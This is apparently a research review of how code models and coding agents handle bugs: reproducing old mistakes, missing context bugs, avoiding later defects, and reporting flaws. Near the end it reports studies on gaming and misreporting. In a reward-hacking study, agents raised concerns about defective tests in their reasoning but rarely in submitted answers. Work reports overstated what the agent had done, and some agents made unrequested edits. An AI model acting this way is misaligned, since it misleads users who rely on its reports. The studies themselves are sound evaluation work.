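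One of the buggy functions is meant to list the planets whose orbits lie between those of two given planets. It looks up both planets in a list ordered by distance from the sun and returns the part of the list between them. For Jupiter and Neptune, it correctly returns Saturn and Uranus. For Earth and Mercury, it returns nothing instead of Venus, because it starts just after Earth and Mercury comes earlier in the list. The researchers chose bugs like this because they expected them to be common in the public code that Codex was trained on.

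Codex wrote worse code after buggy examples than after correct ones, and the gap was wider for larger models. (The paper plots the pass rates without listing them.) A plausible reason is that larger models are better at imitating the preceding text, including its mistakes. Some prompts also contained a comment telling the model to write correct code even if the previous code had bugs. This helped a little but did not close the gap.

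Codex had nothing to repair in this test. The buggy functions were complete and unrelated to the new problem, so Codex could have done well by ignoring them. The experiment shows that bugs in the context can make new code worse, but not whether the model would fix a bug that kept its new code from working. It does suggest that Codex responded to some difference between the two sets of examples, since otherwise they would have had the same effect. That difference could have been the bugs or something else about how the researchers wrote the solutions.

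### One wrong operator in the opening lines

Dinh and colleagues put the flaw inside the function the model had to finish, as in the running-balance example. They counted an edit to a correct opening as a potential bug if it broke a continuation that had worked before. The model received the description and the edited opening, and succeeded if it produced any complete program that fit the description, even one that discarded the opening.

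The researchers built two sets of problems. For the set with planted bugs, they took correct HumanEval solutions and changed one operator to its opposite, such as `+` to `-` or `==` to `!=`. They kept the change if the solution then failed a test, and cut the program off at the changed line or a later one. This gave 1,896 partial programs from 107 problems. One problem supplied 180 of them, so the researchers averaged the results within each problem before averaging across problems.

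The natural bugs came from programming contests. The researchers paired a rejected program with the accepted one that the same person submitted later, and used the first half of each. After they removed unsuitable pairs by hand, 292 remained. In one pair, the program has to form plurals by adding "es" to words that end in s and "s" to all others. The rejected version contains the line `if s[len(s)-1] != s:`, where `s` is the whole word. The programmer left out the quotation marks around the final `s`, so the line compares the last letter with the entire word. These almost always differ, so the program turns "bus" into "buss".

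The models wrote 100 continuations for each opening. The table shows the average share that passed every test. In the last column, the models received the description without the partial code, except that prompts for contest problems kept the lines that read the input.

| Model and type of bug | Correct opening | Opening with a bug | No opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-2B-mono, planted | 54.9% | 3.1% | 9.3% |
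| CodeGen-16B-mono, planted | 68.9% | 4.4% | 20.2% |
| InCoder-6B, planted | 50.6% | 1.0% | 6.9% |
| CodeGen-2B-mono, natural | 37.8% | 4.3% | 8.6% |
| CodeGen-16B-mono, natural | 49.4% | 8.0% | 17.6% |
| InCoder-6B, natural | 32.3% | 1.8% | 6.4% |

With a single wrong operator in the prompt, the 2-billion-parameter CodeGen-2B-mono scored 51.8 percentage points lower, and the 16-billion-parameter version scored 64.5 points lower. This resembles the Codex result, but here the gap grows mainly because the larger model does better when the opening code is correct. Both models do very badly when it contains a bug.

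All the models did better with no starting code than with buggy starting code. Dinh and colleagues argue that a good tool should treat unfinished code as a hint about what the user wants and, at worst, throw it away.

Because these were pure completion models, to pass they had to notice the bug and then either work around it or write the function again underneath. The 3.1% pass rate therefore doesn't measure how often the model noticed the bug. The models had not been trained to follow instructions or to reason before answering.

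### Whether the models reacted to the bug

The researchers tested whether a bug changed CodeGen-2B-mono's output. They took the planted bugs where the model succeeded with the correct opening but failed with the buggy one, and compared its most common continuation of each opening. The two continuations were the same in 90% of these cases.

One of the functions should return True if any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. It goes through all pairs of positions, and the line `if idx != idx2:` stops it from comparing a number with itself. The researchers changed `!=` to `==`, so the function now compares each number only with itself. The model usually carried on as before, calculating the distance and returning True if it was below the threshold. The distance is always zero, so the finished function returns True for any list with a number in it, provided the threshold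 is positive. In one of the rare successes, the model continued like this:

```python
            if idx == idx2:
                continue
            if abs(elem - elem2) < threshold:
                return True
```

The `continue` statement skips the pairs that match a number with itself, and the comparison runs on all the others, so the changed operator is now correct. It's hard to tell whether the model detected a problem, because `if idx == idx2: continue` is also a natural line to write in a loop like this.

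CodeGen did relatively well when the bug was on or near the last line it received. As in this example, the code after the operator has yet to be written, so the model can adapt it to the bug. If more lines follow the bug, they may already depend on the original operator, which leaves the model fewer ways to work around the bug.

In a further experiment, the researchers took the continuations that the model had written for buggy openings and attached them to the correct openings. For planted bugs, 40.8% of the resulting programs passed, not far below the 54.9% for continuations written for the correct openings, so the model had usually continued as if the operator were right.

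For natural bugs, only 4.6% of the continuations passed after the swap, compared with 4.3% before it. Since the continuations did not fit the correct opening either, the bug must have changed what the model wrote, but without helping. Dinh and colleagues interpret the experiment as showing that models fail to react to bugs, but only the result for planted bugs supports this.

The token probabilities usually showed which line contained the planted operator, at least when the code was known to contain a bug, but this information also had little effect on the continuations.

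### Remedies and what they cost

Dinh and colleagues tried three remedies that needed no retraining of the completion model. The simplest was to delete the partial code. Another was to let the model finish the program and then pass it to RealiT, a model for repairing mistakes such as wrong operators and misused variables. In the third, they used token probabilities to find the most suspicious line, had InCoder-6B rewrite it, and then asked for a completion.

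| CodeGen-2B-mono with each remedy | Planted bug | Natural bug | Correct opening of a HumanEval problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1% | 4.3% | 54.9% |
| Delete the partial code | 9.3% | 8.6% | 9.3% |
| Complete, then repair | 23.6% | 4.7% | 27.7% |
| Rewrite a line, then complete | 24.9% | 7.2% | 49.6% |

The two repair methods helped a good deal with planted bugs, the kind RealiT was built for. They hardly helped with natural bugs, where this model did best without seeing the partial code.

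Trouble finding the bug explains only part of the remaining loss. When the researchers supplied the line with the planted operator instead of estimating it, the pass rate rose from 24.9% to 29.6%, still far below the 54.9% for a correct opening. The rest came from rewriting the line badly or completing the program badly afterwards.

The last column shows the harm done by repairing code that has no bugs. Completing and then repairing gains 20.5 points on buggy openings but loses 27.2 on correct ones, so it helps overall only if more than about 57% of openings contain a bug. Rewriting a line first gains 21.8 points and loses 5.3, so it helps overall if more than about 20% do. The researchers could reduce the harm by rewriting a line only when the model gave a different token a much higher probability. With a strict threshold on the contest problems, the pass rate for correct openings was 37.0%,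 against 37.8% with no remedy, and the rate for buggy ones rose from 4.3% to 7.2%.

Flawed code can also lower a model's performance even when the model is asked to fix it. *Large Language Models for Programming* (2026) compared how well models fixed a buggy program with how well they solved the same problem from scratch. A small model that the paper calls gpt-nano scored about 0.15 lower when fixing. The paper suggests that a model under pressure to make minimal changes focuses on preserving the code's structure rather than on solving the problem. Some of the loss that Dinh and colleagues measured may have a similar cause, since their models also had to work with the given lines, whether or not they had detected the bug.

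### Lines that programmers once got wrong

Other experiments end the prompt just before a known bug and test whether the model reproduces it. Jesse, Ahmed and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs*, used 16,899 bugs from open-source Java projects, each confined to a single statement that the programmers later fixed. The researchers gave the model the code above each statement and compared its continuation with the original bug and the fix.

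Most continuations matched neither the known bug nor the known fix. Among the rest, the bug appeared up to twice as often as the fix. Codex was about equally confident in both. The researchers also added automatically generated comments to the prompt, and most of the models then reproduced fewer of the known bugs. For Codex, even comments derived from the buggy code lowered the ratio of bugs to fixes. A model's chance of getting a line right can therefore change considerably even when nobody mentions a bug.

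The two-to-one ratio comes only from places where a programmer made a mistake, and the code leading up to each one may well make that mistake more likely. The data leaves out places where programmers could easily have made a mistake but didn't, so the ratio does not show that models write more bugs than correct lines in general.

Models might also reproduce a bug because they have memorised it. *Model See, Model Do?* tested this on the same 16,899 bugs with small open models whose main source of training code is public. That code appeared to contain neither the bug nor the fix in 67% of cases, only the fix in 14%, and only the bug in 7%. The models reproduced the bug most often when it was the only version in the training data. But they also wrote the bug more often than the fix when the data contained only the fix or neither version, so memorisation cannot be the whole explanation. Increasing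 the size of StarCoder2 from 3 billion to 15 billion parameters made very little difference.

The models preferred the fix in 68% to 79% of pairs when judged by the least likely token. This is weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than it seems, because the result depends on the measure. Judged by average token probability, all three models in the comparison leaned towards the bug when only the bug had been in the training data. The exception was wrong operators, where the models preferred the correct operator by both of the measures that the study broke down by type of bug, whichever version had been in the training data. This fits Dinh and colleagues' finding that token probabilities are good at exposing a flipped operator.

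### Defects4J and the replication of old bugs

Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on more recent models in *LLMs are Bug Replicators*. They used Defects4J, a standard collection of real bugs from Java projects, and kept the 546 cases in which the programmers had fixed the bug by changing existing lines. For a bug on line 50, the model received lines 1 to 49 and had to continue. They compared the first line it wrote with both the original bug and the fix. As a control, they had the models complete 546 ordinary lines with a similar structure, mostly from the same files.

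A single line usually cannot run by itself, so the researchers measured how closely the text of the model's line matched the buggy line and the fix. The score is the average of two fractions. The first is the length of the longest sequence of characters that two lines share in the same order, divided by the length of the longer line. The second falls as more single-character edits are needed to turn one line into the other. Identical lines score 1. In one example, the programmer wrote `p1.getPathIterator(null)` where the code needed `p2.getPathIterator(null)`. Each call has 24 characters and they differ in one, so the score between them is 23/24, or about 0.96. GPT-3.5 wrote the version with `p1`, which scores 1 against the bug and 0.96 against the fix.

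The researchers set aside any line that scored below 0.4 against both versions because it resembled neither. They counted every other line as correct or buggy, depending on which version it was closer to.

This scoring method can misclassify a correct line. Suppose the bug is `x > 1`, the fix is `x >= 1`, and `x` is a whole number. If a model writes `x > 0`, its line is equivalent to the fix but counts as buggy, because it scores 0.8 against the bug and 0.67 against the fix. When ten volunteers sorted 300 completions by hand, they agreed with the score on 84% of them, but on only 74% in the category of lines close to the fix. The exact matches avoid this problem.

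| Model | Bug-prone line: identical to the fix | Bug-prone line: identical to the bug | Ordinary line: identical to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27.7% | 27.8% | 33.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 22.9% | 16.7% | 45.4% |
| GPT-4 | 12.3% | 10.8% | 29.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 13.9% | 11.9% | 29.9% |

GPT-4 reproduced the correct line in 12.27% of the bug-prone cases and 29.85% of the ordinary ones. Part of this gap is probably because a line that a programmer got wrong is likely to be harder to guess. With near matches included, the seven models in the main experiment averaged 151 correct lines and 149 buggy ones out of 546.

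Guo and colleagues report that 44.44% of the models' errors were identical to the historical bug, but their counts for the individual models add up to 415 of 1,043, or about 40%. The share ranges from 15% for Gemma-7B to 83% for GPT-4o. An "error" here is a line that resembles the historical bug, so lines that resemble neither the buggy nor the fixed version aren't counted.

GPT-4o's 83% is probably largely due to memorisation. Defects4J is an old and widely used collection, and more than half of GPT-4o's lines were identical to either the bug or the fix. Guo and colleagues repeated the test on ConDefects, a set of bugs from October 2021 to September 2023 that is less likely to be in the training data. There, about 21% of GPT-4o's errors were identical to the bug. For Gemma-7B the share was 19%, slightly higher than on Defects4J. The researchers stress that GPT-4o still wrote about as many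 buggy lines as correct ones on the newer data. That is true when near matches are counted, but GPT-4o copied bugs exactly, the behaviour that gives the paper its title, much less often.

They also had a language model choose the best of several completions. Only about half of the chosen lines that resembled either the buggy or the fixed version were closer to the fix, which was no improvement. They asked the model for the highest-quality completion without mentioning bugs, and in many cases there may have been no correct completion to choose.

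The main limitation for the question of spontaneous repair is that the prompt ends before the buggy line. The study therefore measures how readily models reproduce old mistakes, not whether they recognise mistakes already on the page. The researchers also told the chat models to provide only the continuation, "without any additional comments", so a model could not mention a problem elsewhere in the file without disobeying.

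This also limits what the result for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 can show. With near matches included, it wrote 192 correct lines and 178 buggy ones, a ratio similar to the other models'. But its task was to predict one line of a partly written Java file, often without the later code needed to determine the right answer, so it had no flawed line to examine. The result suggests that reasoning doesn't keep a model from writing a plausible-looking bug, but it doesn't show whether reasoning helps a model notice one.

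### Code that is wrong only in its new place

*Coding in a Bubble?*, from January 2026, studies code adaptation, in which a programmer takes code from elsewhere and fits it into a new program. The model receives a description of what the code should do, the reused code, and the class (a group of related functions and data) where the code has to go. It can see the whole flaw and is free to change it, but the researchers don't tell it that the code contains a bug.

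The bugs appear only in the new setting. In one example, a programmer needs a function that combines two status flags and finds code that adds them with `+`, which is a sensible way to combine two numbers. In this class, however, each flag is a separate binary digit, so the right operator is `|`, which switches on every digit that is on in either number. Both operators give 3 for 1 and 2, so a quick test may pass. For 1 and 1, `|` gives 1 but `+` gives 2, which is a different flag.

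To make such bugs in large numbers, the researchers started with 410 working functions and blanked out parts of them, such as all the operators or one of the conditions. They had language models fill in the blanks from the description alone, without seeing the surrounding class. They kept the results that differed from the original at the blank and failed the tests. This produced 3,683 pieces of code, many with several bugs. The bugs fall between planted and natural, because the researchers chose the places but the models were trying to write correct code. Human checkers reviewed a sample of 348 and found that about 91% met all the criteria. Most of the others contained a bug that was visible without the class.

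The researchers then tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-Coder-Plus and Kimi-K2, four non-reasoning models from 2024 and 2025. Kimi-K2 did best. Its adapted code passed the tests 55.93% of the time, and it resolved 52.47% of the individual bugs. A bug counts as resolved only if the model's code there matches the original exactly, so the second figure excludes correct repairs that are written differently. All four models did much worse on bugs in the function's internal logic, such as a condition or a calculation, and none resolved more than about 27% of them.

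The models could often write the correct code when the wrong code was removed. When the researchers replaced each bug with a blank, the models wrote the original code in 71–72% of places, up from 50–55%. For the status flags, GPT-4o chose `|` when given a blank, but kept `+` with 100% probability when the reused code contained it. The blank also shows the model where to work, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of removing a misleading answer from the effect of pointing to the right place.

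For this reason the researchers added a comparison with isolated bugs, which a reader can recognise from the description and the reused code without looking at the class. They had language models insert these at the same places as the context bugs. Both versions show the model complete code, with no blank to mark the bug's location. The table covers only the cases that had both kinds of bug.

| Model | Context bugs resolved | Isolated bugs resolved |
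|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45.0% | 62.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 46.0% | 61.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Plus | 43.6% | 61.3% |
| Kimi-K2 | 55.1% | 72.1% |

One function must generate exactly four numbers for a card game. In the version with a context bug, it generates five numbers and then checks that there are five. This code is consistent and is wrong only because the game needs four numbers. In the version with an isolated bug, the function generates three numbers and then checks that there are five, which would be wrong in any program. The models corrected the isolated bug but not the context bug.

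The models repaired many bugs that nobody had mentioned, especially when the code contradicted itself or its description. They did far better than the completion models that Dinh and colleagues tested, but they were also newer and had an easier task. They could rewrite any line, and a request to adapt code invites changes to existing lines more than a request for the next few lines does.

Some of the gap between the two kinds of bug may come from how the researchers made them. The context bugs came from a model's attempts at correct code, while the isolated ones were deliberate mistakes. After the researchers adjusted for the models' overall performance, each of the four ranked last on the context bugs it had generated. As with the circuit designs and OpenAI's code reviewer, a model seems to have particular trouble with mistakes that look right to it.

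### Missed bugs and bugs left in place

When the models failed, they most often copied the bug into their answer. They gave the copied tokens an average probability of 0.983, which the researchers take as a sign that the models considered the code correct. This is weak evidence, because models usually assign high probabilities to text copied from the context, whether it is right or wrong.

For a more direct answer, the researchers also had the models explain their changes. In 49 of the 50 explanations they read, the model had not identified the bug. In one of those 49, involving a function that can return no value at all, the model wrote that it had made no adaptations "because the provided code is correct". In the remaining case, the model identified the bug and fixed it, perhaps because explaining its changes made it reason about them.

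Of these experiments, this one comes closest to distinguishing a model that missed a bug from one that saw it and carried on, and it strongly suggests that the models missed the bugs. But the 50 cases seem to come from bugs that the models had already overlooked, so the 98% is not a rate for all context bugs. Asking a model to explain its changes is also different from asking whether the code has a bug. A model that changed nothing has little to explain, and might still have found the problem if the researchers had asked whether the function suited the class.

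Reasoning models might do better at adapting code because they can compare the function with its surroundings before writing, but their reasoning doesn't necessarily include a search for bugs. *Does More Thinking Pay Off?* (2026) sorted the contents of 104 reasoning traces by purpose. In bug-fixing tasks, the models used their reasoning to find the failure and decide on a repair. In code-writing tasks, they mostly interpreted the request, chose an approach and checked their own candidate code, and they spent none of their reasoning on diagnosing a fault. The writing tasks contained no failing code, so they didn't test whether the models would notice a bug. A model that treats a completion as a writing task may well reason in the same way, even when the given lines contain a bug.

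None of these completion and adaptation experiments also tests whether the same model can tell, when asked, if the same code contains a bug, and no other published completion study seems to do so. Without that comparison, a model that copies a bug could be unable to detect it under any prompt, or it might have found the bug immediately if asked. The test would also need to include correct versions of the same code, to identify models that call everything buggy.

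A question about bugs is hard to mark when the program is incomplete. *When is LLM-Based Program Reasoning Correct?* (2026) argues that a bug report about a fragment of code is right or wrong only relative to assumptions about how the fragment might continue. For example, reporting `if idx == idx2:` as a mistake is correct if the next line calculates a distance, but wrong if it is `continue`. The adaptation test mostly avoids this difficulty because the model receives a finished function and the class it has to fit. Adding a question about bugs to that test would be fairly simple, and the tests for each function already determine the right answer.

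## Coding tasks with a defect nobody mentions

In the completion and adaptation experiments, the flaw was already in the code the model received. A coding agent given a whole repository and a request for a change can also create the flaw itself. Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, tested this with Foresight-SWE, a benchmark of 212 tasks from 35 open-source projects. Each task comes from two real pull requests. The first made a useful change but left a defect, which the second repaired a median of 88 days later. The agent receives the first pull request's task and no hint of the defect.

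One such pair comes from Pytest, a tool that finds and runs a project's tests. A contributor's pull request changed how Pytest recognises a virtual environment, a folder that holds installed packages. The new code looked for Python's standard marker file and passed review. But environments made with the package manager conda don't have that file, so Pytest began collecting test files from the installed packages too. The problem surfaced 23 days later, and a second pull request fixed it two days after that.

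### How the benchmark pairs a change with its later fix

Patel and colleagues started with 11,609 candidate pairs, each matching a bug fix with the earlier pull request thought to have caused the bug. For some pairs, a maintainer had named that pull request. For most, the researchers took the lines changed by the fix and found the pull request that had last modified them. This method often identifies the wrong pull request, such as one that only moved the lines to another file. In cases where maintainers had named the cause, tracing alone was wrong 34% of the time. After language models rejected the doubtful pairs, about 8% of the remaining pairs were wrong.

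The researchers then ran each project's tests at several points in its history. They kept a pair only if the tests for the later fix failed right after the first pull request, which confirmed that the defect was already there. A language model wrote a description of the original task. The description had to state the intended behaviour without revealing the defect or prescribing the developer's solution, because an agent told to use the flawed method could hardly avoid the flaw. A co-author who had not helped to build the benchmark checked a tenth of the tasks and judged about 91% of the pairs genuine and the rest debatable.

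An agent solves the task if its code passes the tests for the requested change and breaks no existing test. The main score, the foresight resolve rate, also requires it to avoid the later defect:

*foresight resolve rate = tasks where the task tests, existing tests and defect tests all pass ÷ all tasks.*

Claude Opus 5 solved 165 of the 212 tasks and avoided the defect in 52 of those 165. Its foresight resolve rate is therefore 52/212, or 24.5%, the highest of the eleven models. The last column below gives the 52 as a share of the 165 tasks it solved.

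| Model | Solved the task | Also avoided the defect | Share of solved tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 77.8% | 24.5% | 32% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash Next | 92.0% | 20.8% | 23% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.4% | 18.4% | 22% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 80.7% | 11.3% | 14% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 18.4% | 6.1% | 33% |
| Average of all eleven | 60.7% | 14.8% | 24% |

Being better at the task did not make a model much better at avoiding the defect. Qwen3.8 Flash Next solved five times as many tasks as the small Qwen3.5-27B, but avoided the defect in a smaller share of them. (The small model probably solved mainly the easier tasks, whose defects may be easier to avoid as well.)

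A language model judged that 125 of the 212 repairs would take a developer less than 15 minutes. The average foresight resolve rate was 18.3% for these and 2.1% for the hardest. Agents also did worse on defects that silently give a wrong result (12.5%) than on those that raise an error (18.5%), presumably because they can see an error when they run their code.

These scores don't show that agents are worse than people. In every pair, a human author missed the defect and the project merged the change, so the original developers would score zero. The benchmark also excludes changes that caused no later trouble, so the average across all programming work would probably be much better.

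### A generator that runs out

One of the defects that all eleven models failed to avoid has a one-line fix. The project is a library that builds classes from lists of fields, and it lets users supply a function that alters the list. The library originally checked the order of the fields before calling the user's function. The task was to change the order of these operations. In simplified form, the result looks like this:

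```python
fields = user_function(cls, fields)
check_order(fields)
build_class(cls, fields)
```

This works if the user's function returns a list. Many users, however, had written it as a generator, which produces its values one at a time and can be read only once. `check_order` reads them all, and `build_class` then gets nothing. The later fix was to store the values before anything reads them:

```python
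fields = tuple(user_function(cls, fields))
```

Before the change, the library read the generator's output only once, so there was no bug to find. To avoid introducing one, the agent would have had to check what kinds of value users' functions return and what happens when the new code reads one twice. In the running-balance function, by contrast, the wrong `-=` is already in the code that the model receives. In other pairs, the first pull request added a feature that failed on some input, without breaking anything that had worked. In both kinds of pair, the agent's task is to avoid writing a bug, so a low score is only indirect evidence about whether models repair existing bugs unasked.

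The agent's other score, the average share of defect tests passed, is hard to interpret for a related reason. If the requested change introduces the defect, an agent that fails to make the change may still pass the defect tests. Qwen3.5-27B solved few tasks but passed 26% of the defect tests on average, more than GPT-5.6 Sol.

### The same defects with a description

Patel and colleagues then gave five of the models a description of each defect and the code as it stood just before the real fix. The models repaired 91.2% of the defects on average, and the lowest rate was 85.9%. Their average foresight resolve rate was 19.9%. Yao and colleagues had found a similar increase in web applications.

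The comparison rules out the explanation that the repairs were too difficult. It is weak evidence about whether the models could have found the defects on request, because the description again supplies the diagnosis. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026) reports a similarly high repair rate for mistakes in an agent's reasoning. When a single message corrected the agent's key false claim before the agent submitted its work, it fixed the linked defect in 89% of cases, usually by revising about 13 lines.

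The comparison between 91.2% and 19.9% is also slightly unfair to the unaided agents, because the agents given a description started from a working version of the original change, while the unaided agents had to write that change and lost credit if they got it wrong. Even when their change didn't have to be correct, the unaided agents passed only 27.6% of the defect tests on average, so most of the gap remains.

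### Requests for foresight or self-review

Measuring on-request detection would require telling an agent to look for problems without naming them. Patel and colleagues came close to this with three of the models. In one version of the prompt, they warned the agent that the description might not cover every edge case (an unusual input or situation) and asked it to work out the missing ones. They suggested reading how other code calls the code being changed and what neighbouring code already handles. They also told the agent to stay within the requested behaviour and not to harden unrelated parts of the project. In another version, the agent finished its work, then ran its coding tool's built-in review command and repaired whatever it found. A third combined the two.

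| Model and request | Solved the task | Also avoided the defect | Defect tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, task only | 84.4% | 18.4% | 24.0% |
| with edge-case prompt | 82.5% | 31.6% | 39.8% |
| with self-review | 69.8% | 24.1% | 34.1% |
| with both | 70.3% | 32.5% | 44.9% |
| Claude Opus 5, task only | 77.8% | 24.5% | 30.6% |
| with edge-case prompt | 75.5% | 32.5% | 44.0% |
| with self-review | 68.4% | 35.8% | 46.4% |
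| with both | 64.6% | 35.8% | 53.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, task only | 59.9% | 17.0% | 28.8% |
| with edge-case prompt | 44.8% | 13.7% | 31.9% |
| with self-review | 57.1% | 18.4% | 30.5% |
| with both | 42.5% | 14.2% | 32.8% |

In the results table from Patel and colleagues, reproduced here, Opus 5 gained 11.3 points from self-review and 8.0 from the edge-case prompt. Self-review raised the score of all three models, though for Sonnet 5 the gain was three tasks out of 212. In their introduction, however, Patel and colleagues credit prompting for edge cases with a gain of 11.32 points for Opus 5 and write that popular code-review skills do not raise the foresight resolve rate.

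Every intervention also reduced the number of tasks solved. For GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5, the loss was small when the prompt told them to consider edge cases from the start, and larger when they reviewed finished work. Sonnet 5 solved so many fewer tasks with the edge-case prompt, alone or with self-review, that its score fell below the original.

The losses came at least partly from extra changes. In one task, the networking library aiohttp sometimes released a connection too early when a program cancelled a request. The developer's fix didn't properly distinguish releasing a connection from closing it, and a later pull request restored the distinction. Given only the task, Opus 5 made the same mistake. With the edge-case prompt, it anticipated the later fix but also made cleanup changes that broke the tests for the original task.

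So the models had some ability that the plain request did not bring out. But asking for foresight, a review, or both left most of the gap between the results with the plain request and those with a description of the defect. Asking for both raised the share of defect tests that Opus 5 passed from 30.6% to 53.0%, while a description of the defect let it repair 91.5%. The two requests therefore closed at most 37% of the gap for Opus 5. The corresponding figure is about 30% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 7% for Sonnet 5. The models probably would not have found many of the defects even on request, at least with a request this general. Asking about one suspicious line might have worked better, but somebody would first have to suspect that line.

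The benchmark may also give inflated scores to agents that add checks everywhere. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that their score doesn't penalise unnecessary defensive code, which a maintainer would have to read and might well reject.

### Security flaws that human developers introduced

In *SecureVibeBench*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) had earlier used a similar design for vulnerabilities. They took 105 memory-safety flaws, which let a program read or write memory it should not touch, from 41 C and C++ projects. For each flaw, they identified the change in which a developer introduced it and gave the agent the code from just before that change. To confirm they had the right change, they ran a program that triggers the flaw and checked that it did so on the version after the change but not on the one before.

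The requests describe the feature to build but don't mention security. A solution counts as correct if it behaves like the developer's version on the project's tests. The researchers then run the triggering program again and scan the new code with Semgrep, a tool that looks for suspicious patterns.

The best combination, the agent framework SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote correct code for 46.7% of the tasks and code that was both correct and free of warnings for 23.8%. That model is more than a year old, and the second figure is somewhat too low. The researchers examined 120 flagged programs by hand and judged about half the warnings to be false alarms, but about one in nine was a real vulnerability, and many others could be dangerous in some conditions.

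As with the generator, the code the agent received did not contain the flaw. Both benchmarks measure whether an agent foresees the consequences of its own work, not how it treats a bug already present when the task begins.

### Earlier mistakes under a new request

A third benchmark does start many of its tasks on faulty code. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) give an agent 20 requests in a row on the same Python project. They built 280 of these chains from the histories of 140 projects. Each request starts a new conversation, so the agent works on the code it left after the previous request but remembers nothing of the earlier conversations. Hidden tests check the code after every request, but the agent never sees the results. When it makes a mistake that its own tests don't catch, the next request starts on code with a natural bug that nobody has mentioned.

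At that next request, the ten models repaired between 7.9% (Kimi K3) and 30.1% (Claude Opus 5.5) of the newly failing tests. GPT-6 Astra repaired 12.0%. This is probably the most direct measurement of spontaneous repair in a realistic setting, but it is imprecise. The new request may not involve the faulty code, and an agent that rewrites a function for another reason can remove a bug without noticing it.

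Agents failed about twice as often on requests that began from broken code, partly because requests that follow a mistake tend to be harder. But when they attempted the same requests on the developers' code, they failed 9 to 19 percentage points less often. An agent's own code was nearly as good a starting point as the developers' if it passed the tests, so the unnoticed mistakes caused most of the harm.

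When the agent made a mistake, Cuadron and Gupta also tried telling it only that verification had failed and giving it one chance to repair the code. With that message, the models fixed 28% to 60% of the newly failing tests. Opus 5.5 rose from 30.1% to 60.0%, and GPT-6 Astra from 12.0% to 39.3%. Restarting the agent on the same code without the message did not help, so the extra turn alone can't explain the improvement.

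This comparison is more informative than the one with described defects because the message contains no diagnosis, so the agent still has to find the fault and fix it. In a good number of cases it could do both once it knew that a fault existed. At least for those bugs, lack of ability does not explain the earlier failure to repair them. More detail helps further. For GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3, a single message naming the failing tests helped about as much as three rounds of rejection without details.

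But in ordinary work, an agent has to judge for itself whether something is wrong, and the models were very poor at this. Cuadron and Gupta gave each of the ten models 2,180 finished implementations to review. Half were wrong, and each wrong one was matched to a correct one that the same model had written for the same request. The models' verdicts were right 53% of the time. Seven models accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code, while the three OpenAI models rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code.

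That is far below the best results on Mahmud's circuit designs, but those were short modules, while these mistakes were in whole repositories. The agents that made them had also submitted the work as finished, usually because their own tests had passed. Like the bugs that Dong studied, these mistakes had already gone unnoticed in one round of checking.

If a model can't tell wrong code from correct code even when asked, that alone explains why it doesn't repair the code unasked. The results therefore fit a mixed explanation, in which the model can't find some bugs even when asked and could find others but doesn't look for them. None of these benchmarks separates these two kinds of bug by comparing how an agent treats a known bug with its answer to a direct question about the same file. They also score only the code, so an agent that left a bug alone but told the user about it would get no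 credit.

### Flaws that agents mention

There is less evidence on how often agents report a defect unprompted than on how often they repair one. These reports usually appear in the agent's final message.

Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, gave eight models programming problems with defective tests. Some tests rejected valid answers, and others contained wrong data. Across 1,800 runs, the models expressed a concern about the tests in their visible reasoning or in code comments 44.3% of the time, but did so in the submitted answer, the one place where a user would be sure to see it, only 11.8% of the time. Most of the concerns raised in submitted answers came in versions of the experiment where the model had a tool for reporting problems, and the tool's reply invited the model to mention the issue in its answer too.

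These defects were in the tests rather than in the user's program, and an agent whose correct answer keeps failing has an unusually strong reason to suspect a defect. The agents were also submitting solutions to contest problems, where reporting a defect may have seemed out of place. They might mention more defects in a conversation with a developer, but they would have less reason to notice a bug that doesn't obstruct the task.

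Real conversations provide some evidence about the accuracy of agents' final messages. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 work reports from developers' sessions against the record of what the agent had done. Of these, 162 (37.2%) contained at least one claim that the record contradicted or did not support. Such claims need not be intended to deceive.

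Yang and colleagues separately analysed 339 claims that agents had retracted or corrected after a user objected. About 69% overstated what the work had achieved. In one case, the user wanted a web page to offer a drop-down list of domains. The agent changed one form, saw the project build successfully, and reported that all the changes were in place, but the page's separate controls for adding and editing entries still used plain text boxes. In another, an agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real program and then said that it should start normally, but the user's next attempt to start it hung.

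An overstated report does more harm than silence, because it gives the user a reason not to check. Users needed a median of three further messages to sort out the disputed claims. But Yang and colleagues counted only false or unsupported statements, so a report that accurately describes a renamed variable and omits an obvious bug in the next function would pass their check. Their 37.2% therefore measures how far users can trust what agents do report. It also comes from developers who had agreed to publish their sessions, so it may not hold elsewhere.

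Another model, GPT-6 Astra, caught 60% of these unfaithful claims when Yang and colleagues gave it the report and the record and simply asked whether there were any. It caught 87%, with fewer false alarms, when they gave it a procedure based on the kinds of error they had identified.

Model developers have begun to measure the honesty of such summaries before release. Digital Applied (2026), a vendor's blog, cites Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (the company's published account of its tests), which reports a dishonest-summary rate of 4.6% on coding work, compared with 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. That is a large improvement if the test resembles ordinary use. The 4.6% can't be compared with the 37.2%, which comes from different models and a different standard, and an honest summary can still omit a bug that the agent never noticed.

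### Staying within the request

Developers' complaints suggest that many of these agents may be doing what users want. *Wink*, a study of coding agents in use, lists "Unrequested Changes" as a type of misbehaviour, which includes edits to files unrelated to the request. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on rewards for coding agents, classes some negative user feedback as "overaction", with "I didn't ask you to change that" as a typical complaint. Learning from such feedback could discourage an agent from changing neighbouring code, even when it notices a defect there.

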